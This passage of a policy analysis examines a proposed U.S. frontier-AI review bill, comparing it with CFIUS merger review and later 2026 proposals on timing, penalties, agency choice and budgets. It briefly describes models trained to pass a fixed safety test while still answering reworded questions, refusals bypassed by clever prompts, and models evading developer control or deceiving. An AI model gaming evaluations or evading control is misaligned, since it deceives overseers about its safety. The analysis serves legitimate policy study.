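The company could have appealed in November instead of rebuilding its filters. The bill does not bar it from requesting a re-review and an appeal at the same time, but neither request suspends the prohibition.

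Even if the Secretary sides with the company in June, the victory may be worth little. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI:

14 points × 319 ÷ 365 ≈ 12 points

A model that matched the best in August would be about 12 points behind the best by June. Epoch AI also found that the leading open-weight models have been about 8 points behind the leading closed ones on average since January 2026. If that gap held, people could download a better model for free by the time the company won its re-review. The company would mostly benefit from the re-review by learning what its next model needed. A refused developer would have to win within the first few months for the refused model to still be competitive.

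### Whether a developer has to wait

The bill doesn't clearly require the company to hold its model back while officials review it, though the calendar depends on that. A developer must run the evaluation and send the notice, and nobody may release a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but no clause forbids release between the notice and the Under Secretary's decision. On a literal reading, the company could have sent its notice on August 3 and released the model to the public on August 4.

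The drafters surely expected developers to wait, since they called the procedure a "pre-deployment review" and wrote throughout of a person "seeking to deploy" a model. But the bill lacks the explicit waiting period that Congress wrote into merger law. Under the U.S. Code, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and may not complete the deal until a waiting period has expired. Applied Antitrust (2026), a set of course materials on merger law, says the first stage usually lasts 30 days. It explains that the rule exists because a bad merger is hard to undo once the buyer has fired key employees or sold factories. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo.

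The Secretary of Commerce could close the gap by regulation. The Secretary may set timelines for the duties in section 8, which include the notice, and so could require developers to send it at least 95 days before release, enough time for the 90-day review and the five days for announcing the result. A court would probably accept this as a timeline. Putting the requirement in the statute would be safer, because the Secretary doesn't have to set timelines and the next Secretary could repeal them. A required wait would also revive part of the First Amendment objection to licenses, since every developer would again have to hold back a model while officials examined it.

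The sponsors' phrase "presumption of approval" appears nowhere in the bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) both repeated it as if it were a requirement of the legislation. The phrase is a fair summary of the bill's effect, because a developer doesn't need anyone's approval. But an official or judge deciding a doubtful case would have no text to apply. The sponsors could have added one sentence allowing a developer to release its model on the 96th day unless the Under Secretary had prohibited it.

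### When the deadline passes in silence

Such a sentence would also have settled what happens if the Office misses its deadline. The review "shall be completed" within 90 days, but the bill doesn't specify what happens if it isn't. Since nobody has prohibited the model, the developer can release it. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could still prohibit it on, for example, day 120.

The government would have the stronger argument that missing the 90-day limit doesn't remove its power to issue a prohibition. The Under Secretary may issue one only after notifying the developer within five days of completing the review, but the bill doesn't make the 90-day limit a condition of that power. A lawyer for the Office would argue that the drafters could have done so and chose not to. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to take away an agency's power because of a missed deadline when Congress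 hasn't specified a penalty. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), it let the Secretary of Labor pursue misspent grant money after the department had missed a 120-day limit. The developer's best reply would be that a 90-day limit means nothing if officials can ignore it.

A company that released its model on day 91 might have to withdraw it a month later, after hospitals and software firms had built products on it. If the company had published the weights, an order to withdraw the model would come too late to matter. An office that never opened a review would be in a weaker position, because it could hardly start one on day 120, when the review would already be overdue. The bill also doesn't let officials examine a model again if someone discovers a flaw after release.

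### What CFIUS can do that the Office could not

The CFIUS statute in the U.S. Code and the bill both start the clock on "the date of the acceptance of written notice". The bill's 90 days also equal the two main stages of a CFIUS case added together, 45 days of review and 45 of investigation. The first stage has grown over time, from 30 days in the U.S. Code (2014). The longest CFIUS case, with one extension and the President's time to decide, takes 120 days from acceptance:

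45 + 45 + 15 + 15 = 120

| | CFIUS | The Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review | The parties to a deal, the Committee or the President | The Under Secretary, but only after the developer sends a notice |
| Time to accept a notice | 10 business days to accept it or comment, if the parties agree that the law covers the deal | No limit |
| Short form | A declaration of about five pages, with an answer in 30 days | None |
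| Holding things still during a review | The Committee may suspend a pending deal | No such power |
| Conditions | The Committee may negotiate or impose them | None |
| Reopening a finished case | Allowed after false information or a serious breach of conditions | No provision |
| Final decision | The President, whose decision courts can't review | The Under Secretary, with an appeal to the Secretary |

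The bill sets no time limit for accepting a notice, which could undermine its 90-day deadline. The Under Secretary could leave a notice unaccepted for weeks, and developers could not proceed in the meantime if regulations required them to wait. CFIUS, by contrast, has to respond to a notice quickly and explain what is missing from it.

The most important difference from CFIUS review concerns conditions. If a foreign buyer wants an American company that handles sensitive data, CFIUS can approve the deal on certain terms, for instance that only Americans control the servers. It may accept terms only if it finds that they resolve the security concern, after considering whether it can check and enforce them. One agency then monitors the company, and if the company breaks the terms, the agency can go to court or require notice of its future deals for up to five years. CFIUS must also drop conditions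 that a threat no longer justifies.

The Under Secretary could only prohibit a model or allow it without conditions, since the sponsors had dropped the framework's tiers. The invented model that finds flaws in software, for example, was safe enough for the public only with its filters on. CFIUS-style conditions could require the company to keep the filters on, keep the weights private and report serious misuse every month. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to ban a useful product or allow it without any of those requirements.

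Some bargaining would still happen. The Under Secretary could explain in a refusal that the filters were too weak, and the company could return with better ones and a promise to keep them on. But the promise would have no legal force, so the company could pass the re-review and switch the filters off a month later without breaking any condition. It might also be able to publish the weights of a model that officials had approved as a chatbot, because the bill requires a notice before a developer deploys a model but doesn't clearly require another when the developer changes the kind of release. Regulations could require the notice to specify the kind of release and require a new notice for any wider release. But regulations could not easily create a power to impose conditions if Congress had left that power out of the law.

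### Penalties and a way around them

The bill's only crime would be knowingly releasing a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Under Secretary "shall" issue a fine of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the law or its regulations, such as skipping the evaluation or failing to register a data center. The fine is compulsory but has no minimum, so an official who favored the company could make it negligible. The Center for AI Policy wrote that the penalties applied to "known violations", but only the prison term depends on knowledge. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a company to comply.

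A developer that notified the Office, received a refusal and released its model anyway would risk prison, but one that published its weights without notifying the Office would risk only fines and a court order. This is because the prison term depends on a prohibition, which depends on a review, and the Under Secretary can't open a review until the developer sends a notice. A court order could not bring back weights that were already published, and fines may do little to deter a rich company or a small group that can't pay them.

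CFIUS avoids this problem because it can review a deal on its own initiative and must maintain a process for finding deals that nobody reported. The sponsors could have let the Under Secretary review any covered model, with or without a notice, and made it a crime to knowingly release one without notifying the Office.

### Letting developers grade their own tests

The bill lapsed 15 days after its introduction, which left little time for organized opposition. The published reactions came mostly from groups that wanted a law of this kind. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a major step forward". Under the bill, developers would do the testing, and the evaluation would cover only the five listed threats. Carson's organization, however, described the Office as testing frontier models and the bill as guarding against misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers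 didn't intend). Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, made the strongest claim, that the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation".

The main objection to the security half of that claim is that AI companies should not grade "their own homework", which is why MIRI asked for outside audits. The bill only partly meets this objection. The developer would still run the tests itself, but the government would design them and could evaluate the results.

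That arrangement is weakest against a company that tries to do well on the test without making the model safer. Suppose the evaluation has 500 questions about pathogens. Once the company has seen them, it can train its model to refuse those 500 and anything worded like them. The model gets a perfect score, but a user who rephrases a question still gets an answer. The Office could make this harder by changing the questions for each model and keeping some secret until the day of the test. Another remedy, in Salvador's licensing plan, is for officials to repeat a sample of the developer's experiments. The bill's review does not include this step, so officials would base their judgment on the results the company had sent.

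An honest company could also get a misleadingly low score because there was no settled way to measure everything a model can do, as MIRI had acknowledged. A developer's staff, who have little reason to keep looking for problems when they have a launch date to meet, might stop after a few hundred prompts, while attackers would try thousands. MIRI also noted that people can get around a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests, even without the weights.

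Self-testing is still much better than nothing, because it would create a record that officials could compare across companies, and a worrying result would give the Under Secretary a reason to look closer. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime under another law, so most companies would probably report what they found. But a company could test its model halfheartedly and report the results accurately without lying. Green-Lowe's "great deal of security" would therefore depend on whether the Under Secretary asked for more than the company's report. The power to demand additional materials might include access to the model. If it did, officials could run their own tests during the 90 days, which would meet much of MIRI's objection.

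### What 90 days costs

The claim that the review would have little or no cost is true of the bill as written, mostly because a developer might not have to wait. If regulations required a wait, the cost would depend on how quickly a new model loses value.

The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 90-day review takes almost 13 weeks, so the typical leader would have lost its place before its review ended. Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 led for about a year and OpenAI's o1 for a little over three months. No other model has led for longer than a review would take.

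OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro shows what this would mean for a single product. It came out on December 11, 2025, with a score of 154.7, the highest in Epoch AI's table at the time. If OpenAI had held it back for 90 days, it would have reached the public around March 10, 2026. By then five newer models had higher scores, including three of OpenAI's own:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
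| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 5, 2026 | 155.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 19, 2026 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 |

The example exaggerates the harm in one respect. If all six models had been covered and each had waited 90 days, they would have come out in the same order, just later. The gaps are also small. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances about 3.5 points in 90 days, roughly the margin of error on a single score. If every developer had to wait, the public would get slightly better models three months later, and developers would lose three months of sales at the start of each product's life. They could recover some of that by preparing the launch during the review, as long as they didn't keep changing the model they had submitted.

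The Under Secretary's discretion makes it possible for a wait to apply to only some companies, which would be much worse than a wait that applied to all of them. If the Office spent 90 days reviewing one company's model and cleared a rival's in a week, the first company could lose the entire period in which its model would have been the best available. The Office could avoid this by announcing a rule in advance, such as reviewing every model whose results exceeded the baseline by a set amount.

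The wait would also not apply to most foreign competitors, or to anyone whose model stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the time of its count, Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average and never less than four. If every leading American model came out three months later, that average lead would shrink to about four months for people buying AI services. Open-weight models have been about four months behind since January 2026, so an American company might be asking customers to pay for a model only a month ahead of a free one. The delay would not set back research, since developers could keep using their newest models internally.

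Companies later objected to a delay of this length. In 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most advanced models before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. President Trump put off signing the order because he worried that it would weaken the American lead over China, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies have an interest in exaggerating the harm of any delay, so their objection is only modest evidence of the actual harm. But 30 days is shorter than the typical seven weeks at the top, and 90 days is much longer.

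A short declaration like the one CFIUS accepts would have suited the bill. Most covered models will probably add little to the baseline, and officials could clear those on a five-page summary within 30 days. Only the few whose results looked dangerous would then need the full 90 days, and three months of lost sales is a reasonable price in those cases.

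## Which agency would be in charge

The framework left Congress to decide which agency would review frontier models. AGORA's copy lists four options, with a short reason for each. The reviews would require biologists, programmers and people with security clearances, and the government would have to hire or borrow them before the first notice arrived.

| Option | The senators' reason |
|---|---|
| A new interagency body modeled on CFIUS | It could draw on each agency's experts and keep the agencies in contact |
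| The Department of Commerce | It already has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports |
| The Department of Energy | It knows supercomputing, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information |
| A new agency | The risks of frontier models don't fit neatly into any existing agency's jurisdiction |

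Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted skilled AI scientists and engineers on staff, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. They did not discuss how long each option would take to set up or how well it would resist pressure from the industry or the White House.

### Expertise and secrets

The Department of Energy has the most scientists. Senator Manchin's office, in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, counted 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department is also best suited to handle nuclear questions. To test whether a chatbot would help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and that information is secret. The department already guards it, and runs classified computers that help maintain the country's nuclear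 weapons.

Commerce is better at measurement. Members of the House (2026), asking for more money for NIST, called it a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. Its AI center, CAISI, already tests frontier models. But according to NIST's page for the center under its newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads only unclassified national-security evaluations. Commerce would have to ask Energy for help evaluating nuclear-weapons risks. Commerce's export bureau also knows the chip trade, which would help in checking large purchases of computing power.

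An interagency body could draw on all of these agencies, but its members would have other jobs. In CFIUS, each department studies a deal with its own analysts, and the Treasury Department chairs the discussion. That works for judging whether a foreign company should own an American one, but testing models requires someone to build the tests, run them on every new model and replace them when they become too easy.

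A new agency would start with no experts and would have to hire AI scientists away from companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks that even CAISI needs to pay its senior researchers more than the normal federal pay scale allows.

### Speed and independence

A president can create an interagency body by signing an order. Gerald Ford set up CFIUS that way in 1975, but presidents could not use it to block a foreign purchase until Congress gave them that power in 1988. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 and chose leaders who already held federal posts, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such a body can meet within days, but it can license or prohibit only what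 existing law already lets its members control.

Creating a new agency would be the slowest choice. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The Commerce and Energy departments would not be the fastest choice, but they would be faster than a new agency because they already have buildings, lawyers and a payroll.

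Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the Commerce Department's main mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which can conflict with keeping a profitable product off the market. The Department of Energy isn't neutral either, because it uses AI in its own research and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. The regulators went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the promotional work ended up in the Department of Energy.

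CFIUS handles the conflict by sharing power. Treasury generally welcomes foreign investment, but Defense and Homeland Security also have a say. The drawback is that the members can fail to agree, as they did in December 2024 over whether to let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. In June, President Trump approved a version with the same buyer and steel mills after the companies accepted new conditions.

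That case also shows that none of the options would limit a president much. The Super Intelligence Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. A new agency may be no safer, because in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could fire the consumer bureau's director at will. Congress can make interference slower and more visible by writing duties, deadlines and reports into law, whichever department houses the office.

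### What the bill chose

The bill combines the Commerce option with part of the interagency one. The Office would be in Commerce, headed by an Under Secretary whom the President would nominate and the Senate would confirm. The text printed by the U.S. Senate requires the Under Secretary to have experience and expertise in national security, but does not require either in AI.

The Office would work with eight named agencies: the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services; the Bureau of Industry and Security; NIST; the National Nuclear Security Administration; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; and the National Security Agency. The President could add others. Each of the eight would lend the Office at least one employee for at least a year, which guarantees only eight borrowed experts. The Office would have about a year to design its evaluation,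 so a biologist lent by Health and Human Services could write the test and return to the department before any company took it.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would consult other agencies during a review at his or her discretion, then decide alone. This avoids the deadlock that CFIUS, an interagency committee, reached over U.S. Steel. But if the nuclear security agency thought a model was dangerous and the Under Secretary did not, the agency could only complain to the White House. A better rule would have let the head of an agency with relevant expertise require a full review, while leaving the final decision with the Under Secretary.

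The Under Secretary would also have to hire staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The Under Secretary could add chemistry, which is missing from the list although chemical weapons are one of the five listed risks.

To recruit these people quickly, the Office could hire up to 50 of them outside title 5 of the U.S. Code, the law that governs most federal hiring, pay and dismissal. It could offer a machine-learning engineer a job without the usual competition and pay more than the normal scale allows. The cap applies only to these special hires, and the Office could also employ ordinary civil servants and borrowed staff. The special hires would lack the usual protections against dismissal, so the Under Secretary could more easily fire the scientists most likely to find something embarrassing.

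The nuclear part of the evaluation would be harder to staff. If its questions about weapon design were classified, a company would need cleared employees and a secure room to take the test. The Office could avoid this by using only unclassified questions, but the test would then reveal less about the danger. The bill does not provide for government scientists to run this part in a national laboratory.

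### What $50 million would buy

The bill authorizes $50 million for the Office and sets no period for spending it. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and could provide less.

The Institute for Progress estimated that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead such as office space and support. At that rate, the 50 special hires would cost:

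50 × $350,000 = $17.5 million a year

The institute also allowed 10 percent more for other overhead, then 10 percent of the new total for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing. If the Office spent its $50 million in a single year on the same pattern, it could employ about 110 people:

$50 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ÷ $350,000 ≈ 110

If the same money had to last three years, the Office would have about $17 million a year, which would pay for about 37 people, fewer than the 50 special hires alone. CAISI had a similar budget in 2026, with $15 million from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

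| Office or proposal | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Office, under the bill | $50 million | All its duties, for an unstated period |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million | Voluntary testing and research |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a 2026 House bill | $20 million | CAISI's current work, written into law |
| The White House's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | More testing, including of Chinese models |
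| Institute for Progress, minimal CAISI | $26 million a year | Basic evaluations and standards |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped CAISI | $84 million a year | Every task the administration has given CAISI |

The institute wants a larger CAISI, so its figures may be too high, but it compared them with staffing at similar organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The British institute seems to be effective. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

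The Office would have some work that CAISI doesn't, because CAISI is not a regulator. Within a year of enactment, the Office would have to finish its standards, evaluation, scoring guides and regulations, and set up reporting for four kinds of company. If the Senate took, for example, eight months to confirm the Under Secretary, the Office would do much of that first-year work without a permanent leader. After that it would review models, issue fines, report to Congress every year and study new risks at least every two years.

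The number of reviews is probably the easiest part of the load. Kumar and Manning's median forecast works out to about 13 new models a year above the threshold through 2026. If the Office gave each one a full 90-day review, it would have about three under way at a time:

13 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.2

A staff of 110 could manage that, especially since companies would run the tests. The larger burden could come from fine-tuned versions, which the forecast leaves out, and from every cloud company with a foreign customer. The institute estimated that developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, and that running evaluations and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million. The total is $38.3 million, excluding some shared costs. So $50 million a year would probably have been enough for the Office, but not $50 million spread over its first several years.

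### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

When the senators introduced the bill, Commerce already had the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in NIST in 2023 to study and test advanced models with companies that volunteered. The sponsors said the Office would work closely with the institute, MeriTalk reported.

Under the bill, the Office would make rules, review models and impose fines, while the institute could give the Office and developers advice and technical help. This division is useful if companies trust it. An engineer who finds that a filter fails on questions about toxins may be more willing to ask a scientific adviser for help than to ask an official who can fine the company $1 million a day. But the bill didn't stop the institute from passing on what companies told it, which could have made cautious companies reluctant to ask for help.

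The bill also left the institute's existence to the executive branch. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the center stayed in NIST and kept its core mission. It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also has a more commercial role, since NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

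In 2026 the White House showed how easily it could control CAISI, which has no statute of its own. In April it removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In May Commerce deleted the part of a web page that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. But NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the reported ban in a letter to two White House officials.

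Burns's successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Supporters of the arrangement say it could bring the center more influence and money. By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

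According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, on June 12, 2026. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. The think tank calls the administration's actions a de facto licensing regime. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the controls, but its findings seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

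Both parts of Commerce named in the framework were involved, but the technical office had the evidence while the export-control side had the power. The bill would have put both in one office, with a fixed test and a deadline, and companies would have received an explanation of any ban. That is a good argument for the sponsors' design, though not for leaving it in Commerce.

The Office would have been better protected than CAISI, since only Congress could have abolished it. The Under Secretary would have had to report the number and outcomes of the Office's reviews each year. But the bill didn't require the Office to publish test results, and a president could still have fired the Under Secretary and put an acting official in the job. That official could have complied with the law without reviewing anything, because the bill allowed reviews but didn't require them. Senate confirmation would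 still have helped, since senators could have questioned a nominee about this in public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House proposal, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint a similar under secretary, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also commission a study of moving the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department.

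### Energy in later bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had called for licensing AI in 2023, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and copies the 2024 bill's definition of "deploy" nearly word for word, but its procedure is quite different.

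| | The bill (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | Energy |
| Time to set up | 180 days | 90 days |
| Risks tested | The five listed risks | Loss of control, deception, weaponization, and threats to infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| Who tests | The developer | The program, with outside assessors where feasible |
| What the developer hands over | Test results, and other materials on request | On request, materials that may include code, training data and weights |
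| What blocks a release | A prohibition after a review | Refusing to take part or to hand over materials |
| Daily fine | At most $1 million | At least $1 million |
| Money | $50 million | None |
| End date | None | After seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The classified testing in the 2025 bill would let Energy's own experts ask models nuclear questions in a secure place, which solves the problem of how to test for nuclear risks. The bill also covers the models' own conduct, which MIRI had urged the Romney group to include. A developer whose model did terribly could still release it, as long as the company had taken part and answered Energy's requests. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted evidence before settling on permanent oversight. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a detailed plan for that oversight, including any licensing the tests seemed to justify and any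 new office or agency needed to run it. The program would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalization.

In practice, Energy might have more power than this suggests. The bill doesn't define what counts as taking part, and it sets no deadline for finishing a test. An official could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more data, and the company could not safely go ahead while a request was open. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicted that active regulation would follow.

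The lack of money would limit that power. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes a now-defunct bill that covered risk evaluation and would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years for AI at Energy. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill authorizes no money, so Energy would have to take testers and computers away from other work within 90 days.

Senator Marsha Blackburn put a program of the same name in the draft of her much larger TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she released in March 2026. The draft would also write CAISI into law at NIST, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier version of her plan would have required frontier developers to report regularly to a third department, Homeland Security, as well as take part in Energy's program, according to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*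 (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued for leaving the testing to CAISI. The foundation, a right-leaning technology think tank, supported writing CAISI into law but saw no reason for Energy to duplicate its work. CAISI already had relationships with frontier developers and the national laboratories, while Energy would get 90 days and no new money. The foundation worried more that the government would become another place to steal model weights from, since a company's most valuable secret can fit on a thumb drive. Hackers got into Energy's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, Russian intelligence breached its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers broke into a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

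The argument about duplication is persuasive, since a company shouldn't have to take two similar tests for two departments. The breaches are a weaker reason to prefer Commerce, because Chinese hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email in 2023. They are a better reason for no department to collect model weights. Officials could test most models through the company's servers, and for the few that need classified questions, a developer could bring a copy to a secure laboratory and delete it afterward. The 2024 bill carries some of the same risk, because it would let the Under Secretary request any additional materials needed for a review.

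In April 2026, the foundation also argued that turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI had settled the debate in favor of voluntary testing, and that Congress should not reopen it. By mid-June, Commerce had imposed export controls on Mythos, and the companies had learned that cooperating voluntarily with CAISI did not protect them from an abrupt decision elsewhere in the government.

Two people told Transformer that some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy would give it classified facilities and distance from a department whose job is to help business. But the center would then be part of a far larger organization with its own AI projects to promote, and it could lose some of the staff who are its main asset. Lending CAISI cleared scientists from Energy's laboratories for its tests for nuclear risks would bring most of the benefit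 sooner. The 2024 bill's rule on borrowed staff was a start, though one person from each agency would not have been enough.

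## Who must prove what, compared with later federal proposals

Any rule that can keep a dangerous product off the market has to settle who must supply the evidence (the burden of production) and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive (the burden of persuasion). A drug company carries both burdens, because it runs the clinical trials and can't sell the drug if the FDA remains unconvinced. In a criminal case, the prosecution carries both. The burden of persuasion matters a great deal for AI models because tests of what they can do often leave experts unsure.

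The framework would require the developer both to provide the evidence and to satisfy the licensing body that its safeguards were sufficient. Under the bill, the developer would still run the evaluation and hand over the results, but the Under Secretary could stop the release only by finding that a risk was insufficiently mitigated. If officials couldn't decide, the model would stay off the market under the framework but could be released under the bill.

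Even so, the government doesn't have to prove much under the bill, because the harm need not be likely, large or imminent. Most of the 2026 federal proposals divide the burden of proof in roughly the same way, but they would let the government stop a model only to prevent a catastrophe.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds duties as a developer grows (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

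| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, register with Commerce, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
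| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The incident reports would fill a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because they cover loss of control over a model even when only the developer uses it.

Registration resembles a license because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives officials no grounds to reject an accurate one. A company that didn't file would pay $10,000 a day.

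The Act licenses only the assessors. To get a license, an independent verification organization would have to show the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it was independent of the industry and had sound methods. It would then see a very large developer's unredacted records and judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. This test is much looser than the framework's "sufficient safeguards" because a very useful model could pass with a higher risk.

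A bad assessment does not stop a release. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommended fixes, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on that response. The Under Secretary could write rules that make some fixes compulsory, but the Act doesn't specify which. The developer also chooses its own assessor, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of those ratings were far too generous. The Act's main protection is that an assessor loses its license if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

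### Emergency orders

Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. MIRI had asked the Romney group to cover evasion of control.

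The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which makes "imminent" less demanding than it sounds. A Secretary could argue that a model with a small chance of causing a disaster in three years poses a present risk. A developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The drafters should have settled this, because it determines how far the Secretary's power reaches.

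The Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning in an emergency. If the developer used all the time available, the sequence would be as follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
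| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting, where officials use it to suspend companies suspected of fraud, it requires only enough information for a reasonable belief. That is a low standard of proof for such a serious claim. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also preside. During those first weeks, courts could review the provisional order only if the developer claimed a violation of the Constitution. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

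This is a better tool than the 2024 bill's prohibition in one respect, because the Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or missing safeguards. A company could then keep selling a model with its filters on. An order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, unless it specified otherwise. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

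The weak point is timing, because a developer may publish its report on a new model at the same moment it releases the model. If it released the weights too, the Secretary might learn of the danger only after thousands of people had copied them. The regular assessments could give earlier warning about the largest companies, but not about the rest. The Act also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but never lower it, though the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

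### Asking a judge first

In the autumn, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2024 bill covers.

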